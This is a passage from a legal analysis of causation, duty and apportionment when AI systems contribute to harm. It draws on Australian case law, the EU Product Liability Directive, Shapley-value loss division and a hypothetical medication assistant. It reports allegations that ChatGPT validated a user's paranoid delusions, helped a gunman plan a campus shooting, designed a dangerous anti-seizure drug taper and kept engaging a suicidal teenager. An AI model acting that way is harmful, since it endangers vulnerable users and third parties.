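If Adam would have died at the same time without the chatbot's alleged conduct, the case would resemble Barnett on factual causation. But earlier risk factors alone do not establish that he would have, because a vulnerable person's death can depend both on the vulnerability and on what somebody else did.

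OpenAI's second point is that its more than 100 directions to seek help may be good evidence that it took care. The Raines could answer that repeating the same advice so often gave OpenAI reason to know that the advice was not working. If reasonable care towards a teenager in that state required something more, such as ending the conversation, his failure to follow the advice would be part of the danger and would not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The same reasoning would apply to his own act if the duty was to protect him from self-harm.

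In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge included Raine in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order coordinating several suits against OpenAI. The procedural order does not decide who caused any death. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published on 1 December, treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

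The Florida State University cases involve a crime against other people. After a gunman attacked the campus in April 2025, the widow of a man who died sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the shooting. In August 2026, a survivor filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

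OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the attacker's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover the company's conduct. In the earlier Character.AI case, a judge rejected the company's free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed.

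OpenAI's argument about duty matters more here than the fact that the shooter acted deliberately. If OpenAI had no duty to guard against such attacks, the shooter's crime is a strong reason to relieve it of responsibility. If it had that duty and enough information to recognise the danger, the crime is what it should have tried to prevent. The claimants would still have to prove that a refusal, a suspended account or a call to the police would probably have made a difference. A man determined to attack a campus might have found the same information elsewhere.

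Two other suits show how the same conversations can lead to different claims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that both estates are suing OpenAI, and that his alleges the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI might have a stronger argument against Soelberg's estate than against Adams's, because she took no part in the conversations at issue. A federal judge did not decide causation either when declining, in April 2026, to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge let the case continue because the state proceedings would not resolve all of the estate's claims.

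The case closest to the medication assistant is reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If they can prove that and show that OpenAI had a duty to prevent dangerous advice about drugs, her death would clearly be the kind of harm that duty is meant to prevent. No clinic was involved as an intermediary, but OpenAI could still argue that she herself decided to follow the schedule without a doctor.

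### Reasons that conflict

A duty's purpose does not settle a case when people disagree about what the duty is for or whether the defendant should have it at all. Courts and scholars then turn to broader policy reasons.

One consideration is control, since it seems fair to place liability on a party that could have prevented the harm. A party can keep control of a product after releasing it. In April 2026, for example, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for several weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). But a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot suspend a user who runs a copy at home.

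Information matters because a party can only guard against dangers that it knows about or ought to discover. The developer may know how often its model outputs made-up numbers, while the clinic knows which patients will receive the drug. Deterrence is a reason to make the party best able to reduce the risk pay if it fails to do so. Insurance is a reason to choose a party that can buy cover and spread the cost among its customers. Fairness counts against leaving an injured patient with the whole loss when others created the danger and profited from it.

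These reasons often agree, but not always. Suppose a developer openly publishes a model with a dose check. The developer warns clearly that fine-tuning can weaken the check and that anyone who modifies the model must test it again. A small firm fine-tunes the model, skips the test and sells it to a clinic that has no reason to suspect a problem. A patient is injured. The firm has no insurance and closes down.

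| Policy reason | Party it favours holding liable |
|---|---|
| Control | The firm, which could have tested the finished model |
| Information | The firm, which had the warning and knew how it had changed the model |
| Deterrence | Mainly the firm, although a company with no money has little to fear from a lawsuit |
| Ability to insure | The developer |
| Fairness to the victim | In practice the developer, the only one of the two that can pay |

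Under the approach in Wallace, the patient would probably lose against the developer. The statute requires a court to find negligence before it considers scope of liability. The developer seems to have taken reasonable care, and its ability to pay does not make it negligent. This result is harsh because it leaves the patient with a claim against a firm that no longer exists. But a court could avoid it only by requiring more of the developer than reasonable care.

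*Wallace* involved a milder conflict. Deterrence and compensation both favoured Mr Wallace, but the High Court preferred an answer based on the narrower purpose of the warning. This suggests that Australian judges will give most weight to the reason for imposing the particular duty, rather than simply count the policy reasons on each side. That approach makes decisions more predictable but gives less help to victims whose only solvent defendant was careful.

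### Whether legislatures should decide

Some people object that judges should leave these choices to legislatures. Members of parliament answer to voters, and they can hear from insurers, hospitals, developers and patients who are not involved in any lawsuit. A court hears mainly from the parties, and its decision imposes liability for past conduct. For example, how much to protect openly released models depends partly on what they contribute to research and competition, and one patient's injury is a poor basis for deciding that.

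But Australian parliaments have already given courts part of this job by telling them to consider whether and why a negligent party should be responsible. A judge also cannot postpone the patient's claim until Parliament has studied AI. Dismissing the claim is also a choice about who should bear the loss, because it leaves all of it with the patient.

Judges have less freedom than the objection suggests, because they must follow earlier decisions and a parliament can change the rule if it dislikes the result, as the states did after the insurance crisis of 2002. But precedent can also preserve an early mistake. The High Court said that under the common-law method a policy choice stands "unless confronted and overruled", so the first few AI cases could bind lower courts long after the technology involved is obsolete.

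The reply works best when a court is applying the purpose of a familiar duty, such as the duty to take care over drug doses. It is weaker when the problem is that a careless firm has no money. A court can order a defendant to pay damages, but only a legislature can require every firm that sells a medical AI system to carry insurance, or set up a fund for patients whom nobody else will compensate.

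## When no one can prove which factor did it

Some patients would lose even against a solvent and careless defendant, because they could not show where the dangerous dose came from. Suppose the medication assistant uses only one source for each answer, either the clinic's dose table or what it learned from the supplier's fine-tuning data, and both contain the same wrong dose. The clinic has lost the log showing which source the assistant used on the day of the injury. Suppose also that the developer was not careless, because nobody could yet reasonably expect a model to check doses against a safe maximum.

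Nobody knows whether the assistant relied on its fine-tuning or on the clinic's table. If it used the table, the clinic's mistake was an ordinary but-for cause, because a current table would have prevented the injury, and the supplier's error had no effect. If it used its fine-tuning, the supplier's error was the but-for cause, because correct data would have prevented the injury whether or not the table was current.

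This differs from multiple sufficient causes, although in both cases each organisation can point to the other. In the original example everyone knew the facts, and the tests gave different answers about whether the two wrong doses were causes. Here, the but-for test, Stapleton's contribution account and NESS in Halpern's stricter form would all identify the cause as whichever source the assistant used, but no one can tell which source that was without the lost log. A better definition of causation would not solve this problem, although it can settle how to describe two known contributions.

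### Inferring causation from the breach

Courts usually deal with missing evidence by drawing inferences. The standard Australian authority is a passage by Justice Dixon in Betts v Whittingslowe (1945), which Hearsay quotes. If someone breaches a duty and an accident of the kind that breach could cause follows, a court may infer that the breach caused it, unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

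Dietrich (2025), in *Inferring Causation*, finds that Australian courts tend to infer that negligence caused the harm when it raised the risk of that kind of harm and nothing else plausibly explains what happened. American courts also look for a large increase in the risk, which Australian judges may assume without mentioning. In an American case from 1885, a woman had to hurry down unlit stairs to a railway platform at two in the morning, and fell. The railway argued that she might have fallen in daylight too. The court inferred that the darkness caused her fall, because unlit stairs make falls more likely and the railway had no other explanation.

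The inference fails when another explanation is about as likely. The High Court of Australia explained in Bradshaw v McEwans (1951) that the evidence need not make the claimant's explanation certain, but it must do more than support conflicting explanations equally well. In Luxton v Vines (1952), an unknown vehicle hit a man who was walking beside an unlit road at night. The driver might or might not have been careless, and the High Court refused to guess. In Lithgow City Council v Jackson (2011), a man lay unconscious in a concrete drain, and nobody had seen how he got there. He claimed that he had tripped over a concealed retaining wall, but he lost because he could plausibly have fallen in at least two other ways.

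The case most like the lost log is probably Langmaid v Dobsons Vegetable Machinery (2014), about a fire in Tasmania. Two of the defendant's employees and one of the plaintiffs' had been welding and grinding on the premises, and the fire broke out long after they finished. The plaintiffs had to show that this work started the fire and that the defendant's employees, not their own, had done the work that started it. Two of the three judges inferred both. One of the defendant's men had welded higher up and later into the evening, which made his work the more likely source of a smouldering ember. Chief Justice Blow disagreed because he thought the welding and grinding were only the "least unlikely explanation" and that nobody could tell whose work was responsible.

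A court could infer that the injured patient's dose more likely came from one of the two faulty sources than from a nurse's slip, because both sources contain that exact dose. To show whether the supplier or the clinic caused the injury, the patient would need further evidence, like the later, higher welding. Replays might provide it. If the assistant used the table for 70 out of 100 similar questions, a court could infer that it probably did so on the day, and the patient would win against the clinic and lose against the supplier. If it used each source 50 times, the two explanations would be equally likely and both claims would fail, although one of the two defendants almost certainly caused the injury.

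Some judges might not accept even the 70 per cent. Justice Heydon dissented in Strong v Woolworths, the case of the dropped chip, because he wanted a court to be actually persuaded of what happened. Despite the arithmetic, he did not believe that the chip had probably fallen before 12.15.

The patient's difficulty exists only because the supplier and the clinic are separate organisations. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), the Privy Council held that the injured man did not have to "lay his finger on the exact person in all the chain". That case was about inferring carelessness from a defect, but the same reasoning applies here. If one company had supplied both the data and the table, the patient would not need to know which of its mistakes caused the harm.

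Judges often justify these inferences by common experience. In a Western Australian case, the court inferred that a security guard would have deterred whoever firebombed a building site, because a firebomber presumably wants to avoid being seen. The gunman at Adeels Palace, by contrast, had not cared who saw him. But judges who rely on experience can reach different conclusions. In Brown v Hewson (2015), a three-year-old boy fell or jumped from a balance beam at a childcare centre. His shoes were on the wrong feet and the beam was about five centimetres too high. One appeal judge blamed only the shoes, another blamed only the height, and the third blamed neither, so the boy won even though a majority had rejected each explanation.

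A judge has no everyday experience of what makes a language model rely on a table rather than its training. The High Court accepted in Amaca v Booth that many causal questions lie outside common knowledge and require expert evidence, and this seems to be one of them.

Some judges have tried to help claimants more. In 2007 the Western Australian Court of Appeal suggested that once a claimant proves a breach and an injury of the kind the breach risked, the defendant must produce evidence that the breach made no difference. The New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected that idea the same year, and Hearsay calls it the "shifting of onus fallacy". The civil liability statutes also keep the burden of proving causation on the claimant throughout. But a defendant who calls no evidence takes a risk, because a court may then infer causation from meagre evidence.

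### Material contribution

A claimant may not have to prove which of two sources caused the harm if both contributed. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw, dust made a worker ill, and his employer was at fault for only some of it. Lord Reid reasoned that the disease came from all the dust together, so it made no sense to attribute the disease to one source or the other. The worker had to prove only that the employer's breach had "caused or materially contributed to" the disease.

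Lawyers disagree about whether Bonnington was an exception to the but-for test. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for' test*, thinks it was not. On his reading, Lord Reid used a composite phrase to cover causes that are neither the only cause nor the main one. The avoidable dust was necessary because the disease would not have occurred as it did without it. The Privy Council took the same view in Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board, treating Bonnington as an ordinary application of the but-for test.

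President Allsop of the New South Wales Court of Appeal took the opposite view in Zanner v Zanner. He listed Bonnington among the decisions that fail the but-for test and now belong under the exception in section 5D(2). Edelman wrote in Lewis that a defendant can, exceptionally, be responsible for materially contributing to a loss that would have happened anyway. His examples included a Scottish case in which several factories polluted a river and the pollution did not depend on any one of them. The High Court thought in Strong that whether cases like Bonnington pass the but-for test would depend on the medical evidence in each.

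Foster is probably right about Bonnington if more dust meant worse disease, since the worker would then have been less ill without the employer's share. His argument is weaker if the unavoidable dust would have made the worker just as ill at the same time. He deals with the river by counting a factor as a but-for cause if it was a necessary member of a set of factors that was sufficient for the outcome. But that is the NESS test, and a court that adopted it would be changing the law while claiming to apply the but-for test.

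If Foster is right, Bonnington adds nothing to section 5D(1), and a claimant in New South Wales must show that the contribution was necessary to the harm as it occurred. If Allsop is right, the claimant can succeed without showing that, but must persuade the court that the case is exceptional.

Amaca v Booth shows that expert evidence can prove causation under the ordinary rule. Mr Booth developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working with brake linings. The defendants relied on studies that seemed to show no extra risk for brake mechanics. The High Court pointed out flaws in applying those studies to mechanics and upheld the trial judge's finding that Mr Booth's long exposure, taken as a whole, had materially contributed to his cancer.

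Material contribution would help a patient who received the drug for ten days, if the drug builds up in the body. Suppose the assistant recommended the wrong dose every day and was equally likely to use either source each time. If the daily choices were independent, the chance that all ten doses came from the same source is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500, so the supplier and the clinic almost certainly both contributed to the build-up. The patient could rely on Bonnington against each of them without the log, provided that each contributed more than a trivial amount.

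The material contribution test would not help a patient injured by a single dose. In Strong, Heydon said that Woolworths' breach had made "either no contribution at all, or the only contribution". The same is true of the supplier's data and the clinic's table when the assistant uses only one of them.

### Liability for increasing a risk

In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims without proof that any particular defendant had contributed to the harm. Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Given the expert opinion of the time, nobody could show which employer's asbestos was responsible. Mondaq's *High Court clears the way for cases of mesothelioma from asbestos exposure* explains that, under the special rule that resulted, an employer could be liable if its negligence had materially increased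 the risk, so a worker could succeed against all the employers.

Four years later, in Barker v Corus, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the total risk. Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma within months. Barker fits the reasoning behind Fairchild quite well, because a defendant who is liable only for creating a risk arguably should pay only for the risk it created. But under Barker, a sick worker doesn't receive full compensation whenever one of the employers has gone out of business.

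A single overdose with a lost log resembles Fairchild. The supplier and the clinic each carelessly exposed the patient to a risk of the same injury, and one of them caused it. The main difference is that one line in a log would have identified the source of the dose, whereas medical science could not have identified which employer's asbestos caused the disease, however good the employers' records were. A court might think that an exception for the limits of science should not cover poor record-keeping. But it would be strange for the patient to be worse off because a defendant lost the evidence.

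Australian courts have not adopted the Fairchild rule. In Amaca v Ellis, the leading case on lung cancer, the estate of Paul Cotton sued over his exposure to asbestos at work. Mr Cotton had also been a long-term heavy smoker, as the High Court of Australia's *Amaca Pty Ltd v Teresa Ellis* (2010) explains. No medical test could show whether smoking, asbestos, both or neither had caused his cancer. All seven judges rejected the claim because asbestos might have been a cause of the cancer but "was not a probable cause", as quoted in Lamppost Blog's *Amaca Pty Ltd v Ellis* (2010).

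But the judges in Ellis did not reject Fairchild. Mr Cotton's estate had not argued that an increased risk was enough, so they thought it unnecessary to discuss cases that depended on that argument. In 2011 Allsop considered both Fairchild and Barker in a later lung cancer case but did not have to choose a test. According to Mondaq's *NSW Court of Appeal reaffirms Australian position on causation*, the trial judge had already found that the contribution of asbestos was not material.

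Ellis also differs from the lost-log case in a way that helps the patient. Mr Cotton's own smoking may have caused his cancer, so a rule based on risk might have made the defendants pay for a disease that no wrongdoer caused. In the lost-log case, both possible causes of the medication harm are wrongs. If the rival explanation were a random error that nobody could have prevented, the case would be closer to Ellis, and the patient's argument would be much weaker.

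Australian courts could adopt Fairchild under section 5D(2), but Dietrich finds that claimants have nearly always failed when they relied on the statutory exceptions. In 2020, the Western Australian Court of Appeal held that the state's exception applies where the nature of the case means that there cannot be evidence of causation, not where the evidence is merely insufficient. Evidence about the source of the dose once existed, so the clinic could argue that this is an ordinary failure of proof.

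With the log lost, a patient in Adelaide might do better than one in Sydney, unlike in the original example. South Australia's exception is narrower, but it covers harms that a court cannot assign to any one of several negligent defendants.

### Presumptions in the EU's Product Liability Directive

Legislatures can also tell courts to presume causation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does this for defective products. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. It also expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, a point on which Australian law is unclear.

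Article 10(1) starts from the conventional rule that the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present technical material in a form people can understand.

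The presumptions come next:

| What the claimant shows | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
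| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the claimant could not prove: the defect, the causal link or both |

The last row contains Article 10(4), the rule on technical complexity. The Directive's preamble gives examples of this complexity, including machine learning as a complex technology and a causal link that is complex to prove because it depends on an AI system's inner workings. Claimants have to argue that they face excessive difficulties but do not have to prove them. They also do not have to explain what is special about the AI system or how that makes causation harder to establish. They must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

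The Directive does not define "likely". The preamble contrasts it with the usual standard in national law, which "often calls for a high degree of probability". The presumption could make a large difference in countries with a demanding standard, but it might add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to prove only that something is more likely than not.

Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions and can also dispute that the claimant faced excessive difficulties. The Directive does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. Article 11 separately lists defences that a defendant can prove, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

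Suppose the injured patient lives in an EU country and sues the supplier as the manufacturer of the assistant. The fine-tuning data still exist, so the patient can prove that the assistant had learned a wrong dose and was defective. (The supplier might reply that a wrong dose is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product, but the patient is complaining about what the software did.) An overdose is the typical result of that defect, so the court must presume that the defect caused the injury, and the patient does not need to rely on Article 10(4).

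The supplier then has to show that the dose came from somewhere else. It might do this with records proving that the clinic was running an older version without the error, or by showing that the table contained a slightly different wrong dose that matches what the patient received. If replays showed that the assistant used the table 70 per cent of the time, a court might accept that as a rebuttal, but at 50 per cent the presumption would probably stand. The loss of the log would therefore count against the supplier, whereas under Australian negligence law it would count against the patient.

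The lost log alone might not trigger a presumption, because a defendant has to disclose only evidence that it has, and the supplier never had the log. But if the law required the assistant to be able to keep logs and it was not, the court would have to presume that the assistant was defective.

The clinic is harder to hold liable under the Directive. Its dose table seems to be information rather than a product, and the clinic is probably not a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the assistant. The patient would have to sue it for carelessness under national law and could not rely on Article 10.

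### When the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text mistakenly excluded that day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the error in May. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. However, software becomes a new product when an update substantially modifies it, and changes from an AI system's continued learning can have the same effect. A medication assistant sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules later.

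A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and many were running late. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, and the law firm knew of no public progress in five more, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

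National laws may also differ where the Directive was meant to make them the same. Reed Smith observes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. The Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

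In 2022, the Commission had proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the *EU AI Liability Directive*. According to its text, when an AI system stands between a person's careless act and the damage, the system's opacity and complexity may make fault and causation excessively difficult to prove. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. That could have helped the patient against the clinic by linking the outdated table to the assistant's answer.

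The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act sets safety duties for companies, and a patient who cannot prove how a clinic's mistake affected an AI system's answer needs help with evidence.

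An Australian court could not easily create presumptions like these for negligence claims, because the civil liability statutes keep the burden of proof on the claimant. Parliament would have to amend the statutes.

### Paying for harms that someone else caused

One objection to presumptions is that they make some defendants pay for injuries they did not cause. Suppose 100 patients suffer the same overdose at clinics that have lost their logs. The supplier's data caused 50 of the injuries and the clinics' tables caused the other 50, but nobody can tell which are which. If the supplier cannot rebut the presumption, it pays all 100 patients, including the 50 its error did not harm. It may then raise its prices or stop selling medical software, which would also harm patients who would have benefited from the assistant.

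But the ordinary rule also gets half the results wrong. If each patient has to prove that the supplier's data probably caused the injury, and the chances are even, the supplier pays nobody, including the 50 patients it injured. The presumption places the loss from errors on a company that sold a defective product rather than on injured people who did nothing wrong. That is a fairly strong argument for the presumption, provided that the claimant first has to prove the defect.

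Defenders of the presumption add that companies control the evidence. The supplier can design the assistant to keep reliable logs, and it understands the software far better than a patient does. A defendant may be better off with no records under the ordinary rule, but the presumption makes good records its best protection. Lawmakers have adjusted the burden of proof elsewhere for similar reasons. The *Comparative study on the implementation of the Industrial Emissions Directive*, by the British legal research institute BIICL, found that all the legal systems it examined were familiar with the idea. The reasons included unequal relationships, such as that between employer and employee, and claimants' poor access to evidence.

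This reply works less well when the defendant did not control the evidence. In the example, the clinic lost the log and the supplier bears the consequences. The supplier could have kept its own copies or required its customers to keep theirs, but patients' privacy might limit what it could copy, and a clinic can lose files even when a contract requires it to keep them. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has even less control over the records. Courts could consider how much control a defendant had over the records when deciding how much evidence it needs for a rebuttal.

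The reply does not work in a case like Ellis, where nobody was hiding or losing anything and doctors could not identify the cause. A legislature might still decide that companies that exposed workers to asbestos should bear the uncertainty, but it would have to justify that by the danger they had created, because better records would not have shown what caused Mr Cotton's cancer.

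## Dividing the loss among those responsible

Causation helps decide who is liable for the patient's injury, and apportionment decides how much each of them pays. A court apportions a loss only when at least two people are responsible for it, one of whom may be the injured person. The causal tests in the earlier sections determine only whether each organisation caused the injury, so the court still has to set each party's share as a number.

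### Who bears the risk that one party cannot pay

Suppose the patient's loss is $900,000. A court finds all three organisations liable and holds the developer 30 per cent responsible, the supplier 40 per cent and the clinic 30 per cent.

Under solidary liability, which English-speaking lawyers usually call joint and several liability, each of the three owes the patient the whole $900,000. The patient can collect it from any of them, but cannot collect more than $900,000 in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim contribution, which means the others must reimburse it for their shares. If the clinic paid everything, it could seek $270,000 from the developer and $360,000 from the supplier.

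Under proportionate liability, each organisation owes the patient only its own share, so the patient has to claim against all three to recover the full amount.

The two rules lead to the same payments if everyone responsible can pay. If the supplier has closed down without insurance, the patient still recovers $900,000 under solidary liability, and the developer and the clinic have to cover the supplier's $360,000 share. Under proportionate liability, the patient recovers $540,000 and bears the other $360,000.

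A victim's own fault reduces the award under both rules. If the patient had ignored a clear warning and the court therefore assigned them 20 per cent of the responsibility, the organisations would together owe $720,000.

Australian law uses solidary liability for personal injury and proportionate liability for most economic loss and property damage caused by carelessness. The patient could therefore recover the full amount from whichever liable organisation can pay. But if the clinic sued the supplier for business lost after the overdose, the supplier could limit its liability to its own share.

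Parliaments introduced proportionate liability after the insurance crisis of 2002, partly because claimants tended to pursue professionals who carried insurance. In Hunt & Hunt, the case about the badly drafted mortgage, the courts applied the rule and put 12.5 per cent of the responsibility on the lawyers and the rest on two fraudsters. The fraudsters were bankrupt, so the lender had little hope of recovering the other 87.5 per cent.

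It seems reasonable to treat the two kinds of loss differently. A lender or a clinic can often choose its business partners, check their insurance and negotiate guarantees, whereas the patient did not choose the supplier and had probably never heard of it. The main objection to solidary liability is that an organisation with 5 per cent of the responsibility may have to pay for everyone else, which could deter large companies from supplying models to small ones. That concern has weight, but the alternative is to leave an injured person who did nothing wrong to bear whatever the other parties cannot pay.

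Courts have not settled which wrongdoers can share responsibility for an economic loss. Lander & Rogers' *Proportionate liability under part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958 (Vic)* describes a Victorian case in which the owner of an aged care facility sued its architect for negligence and its builder for breaking absolute contractual warranties. The architect wanted to reduce its share of the liability by arguing that the builder was also responsible. The owner replied that the builder could not share responsibility because the claim against it did not allege carelessness. The architect relied on Hunt & Hunt, where the majority asked whether the wrongdoers had caused the same damage and did not expressly limit the kind of claim that could be brought against them. In September 2026 Associate Justice Goulden found "doubt and debate" in the authorities and left the question for trial.

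The same dispute could arise if the clinic sued the supplier for carelessness and the developer for breaking an absolute promise that the model would check every dose. If the facility's owner is right, the supplier could not use the developer's broken promise to reduce what it owes.

Solidary liability also makes a broad test of causation riskier for minor contributors. Under the NESS test, the student's forgotten web page was one of 50,000 causes of the wrong dose. If a court also found that the student owed the patient a duty, had broken it and was within the scope of liability, the student would be liable for the whole $900,000. This is a strong reason to apply those other requirements strictly when the causal test is broad.

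### Culpability and causal importance

Australian statutes on contribution and proportionate liability require courts to choose shares that are just, given each party's responsibility for the damage. In Podrebersek v Australian Iron & Steel (1985), a case about a claimant's own negligence, the High Court explained how to compare responsibility. A court compares how far each party departed from reasonable care (its culpability) and how important each party's conduct was in causing the damage. Courts use the same criteria to divide a loss between defendants.

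The harm rule M AND (D OR C) leaves out facts that a judge would want to know when assessing culpability. The supplier may have copied the wrong dose from a respected handbook, or it may have ignored three complaints about the dose. The clinic's table may have been out of date for a week or for six years. The developer may have considered a dose check and rejected it to save money.

Causal importance is harder to define. Of the three mistakes, only the developer's missing check was necessary for the injury, which may suggest that the developer should bear a larger share. But the supplier and the clinic put the wrong dose into the system, and a judge might reasonably think that more important than failing to catch it.

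Judges seldom explain how they get from these considerations to a percentage, and appeal courts rarely change the result, because reasonable people can differ about it. Hilbert lists "who owes what share" among the gaps in the law when many parties build one AI system. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. That would help a judge rank the parties, but not decide whether the most responsible party should pay 40 per cent of the loss or 70.

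### Whether a formula could do it

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published what is now the best-known formula for dividing a joint result. To apply it to the medication assistant, one starts with no mistakes and adds M, D and C one at a time, in every possible order. A mistake's Shapley value is the proportion of these orders in which adding it makes the harm appear.

| Order in which the mistakes are added | Mistake that completes the harm |
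|---|---|
| M, D, C | D |
| M, C, D | C |
| D, M, C | M |
| D, C, M | M |
| C, M, D | M |
| C, D, M | M |

The developer's missing check (M) completes the harm in four of the six orderings, so its value is 2/3. The supplier's data (D) and the clinic's table (C) each complete it once, so each has a value of 1/6. On a loss of $900,000, the developer would pay $600,000 and the others $150,000 each. (The orderings are only a device for averaging, and have nothing to do with which organisation made its mistake first.)

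Shapley values are attractive for dividing a loss partly because they always add up to the whole loss. Two mistakes that play interchangeable roles get equal shares, and a factor that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. The supplier and the clinic also cannot both avoid liability by blaming each other, which the but-for test allows.

The formula also gives a plausible answer for the student's web page. Because any 1,000 of the 50,000 documents were enough to teach the model the wrong dose, the missing check has a Shapley value of about 98 per cent, and each document has an equal share of the remaining 2 per cent. The student's share of $900,000 would be about 36 cents.

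Halpern and another computer scientist, Hana Chockler, proposed a different measure in 2004. Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before a factor became necessary for the outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes. The missing check was necessary without any changes, so k is 0 and the developer's degree of responsibility is 1. The supplier's error becomes necessary once someone corrects the clinic's table, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The clinic's degree is also 1/2 for the same reason.

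These numbers add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a single loss, and Chockler and Halpern did not design them to be. In their example, 11 people vote in an election. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because each alone could have changed the result.

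A court could divide each number by the total, but the answer would then differ from Shapley's:

| Method | M | D | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility, divided by the total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The developer would pay $600,000 under the first method and $450,000 under the third. The calculations don't show which method is better, so a judge would need some other reason to choose between them.

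The results also depend on what the court counts as a single factor. Suppose the clinic was also careless in using the assistant without a pharmacist, who would have caught the dangerous dose. The harm now occurs only if the check and the pharmacist are both missing and at least one source gives the wrong dose. If the court treats all four mistakes as separate factors, the Shapley values are 5/12 each for the missing check and the missing pharmacist, and 1/12 each for the two wrong doses. The clinic is responsible for the missing pharmacist and one of the wrong doses, so it would pay half the loss, the developer 5/12 and the supplier 1/12.

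If the court instead treats each organisation's conduct as one factor, the developer and the clinic pay half each and the supplier pays nothing. On this approach the supplier's data never makes a difference, because a pharmacist would have caught the dose if the clinic had been careful, and once the clinic was careless, its own table was enough to supply the dose. The formula does not determine which way the court should count, and on a loss of $900,000, counting by organisation would save the supplier $75,000.

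The most serious omission from both measures is fault. They produce the same result whether the supplier made an honest typing error or knowingly left the wrong dose in its data to meet a deadline. They also leave out how easily each organisation could have avoided its mistake. Chockler and Halpern's separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person believed about the situation, but not for how far the person fell short of reasonable care, which is what culpability means in Australian law.

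March v Stramare shows how much fault can matter. The parking and the drunken driving were both necessary for the collision, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a degree of responsibility of 1. But the trial judge assigned 30% of the loss to the parking and 70% to the drunken driving, and he had good reason to treat driving drunk at speed as the worse conduct.

A formula could still help a judge assess causal importance, though the final percentages would remain a matter of judgment. If the judge proposed to make the supplier pay much more than the clinic, the formula would show that their mistakes played interchangeable roles, and the judge would need to justify the difference by how much each was at fault.

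### Benavides v Tesla

An American jury had to make such a judgment about a driver and a driver-assistance system. In 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Florida, using Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reports that he ran through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and injured Angulo.

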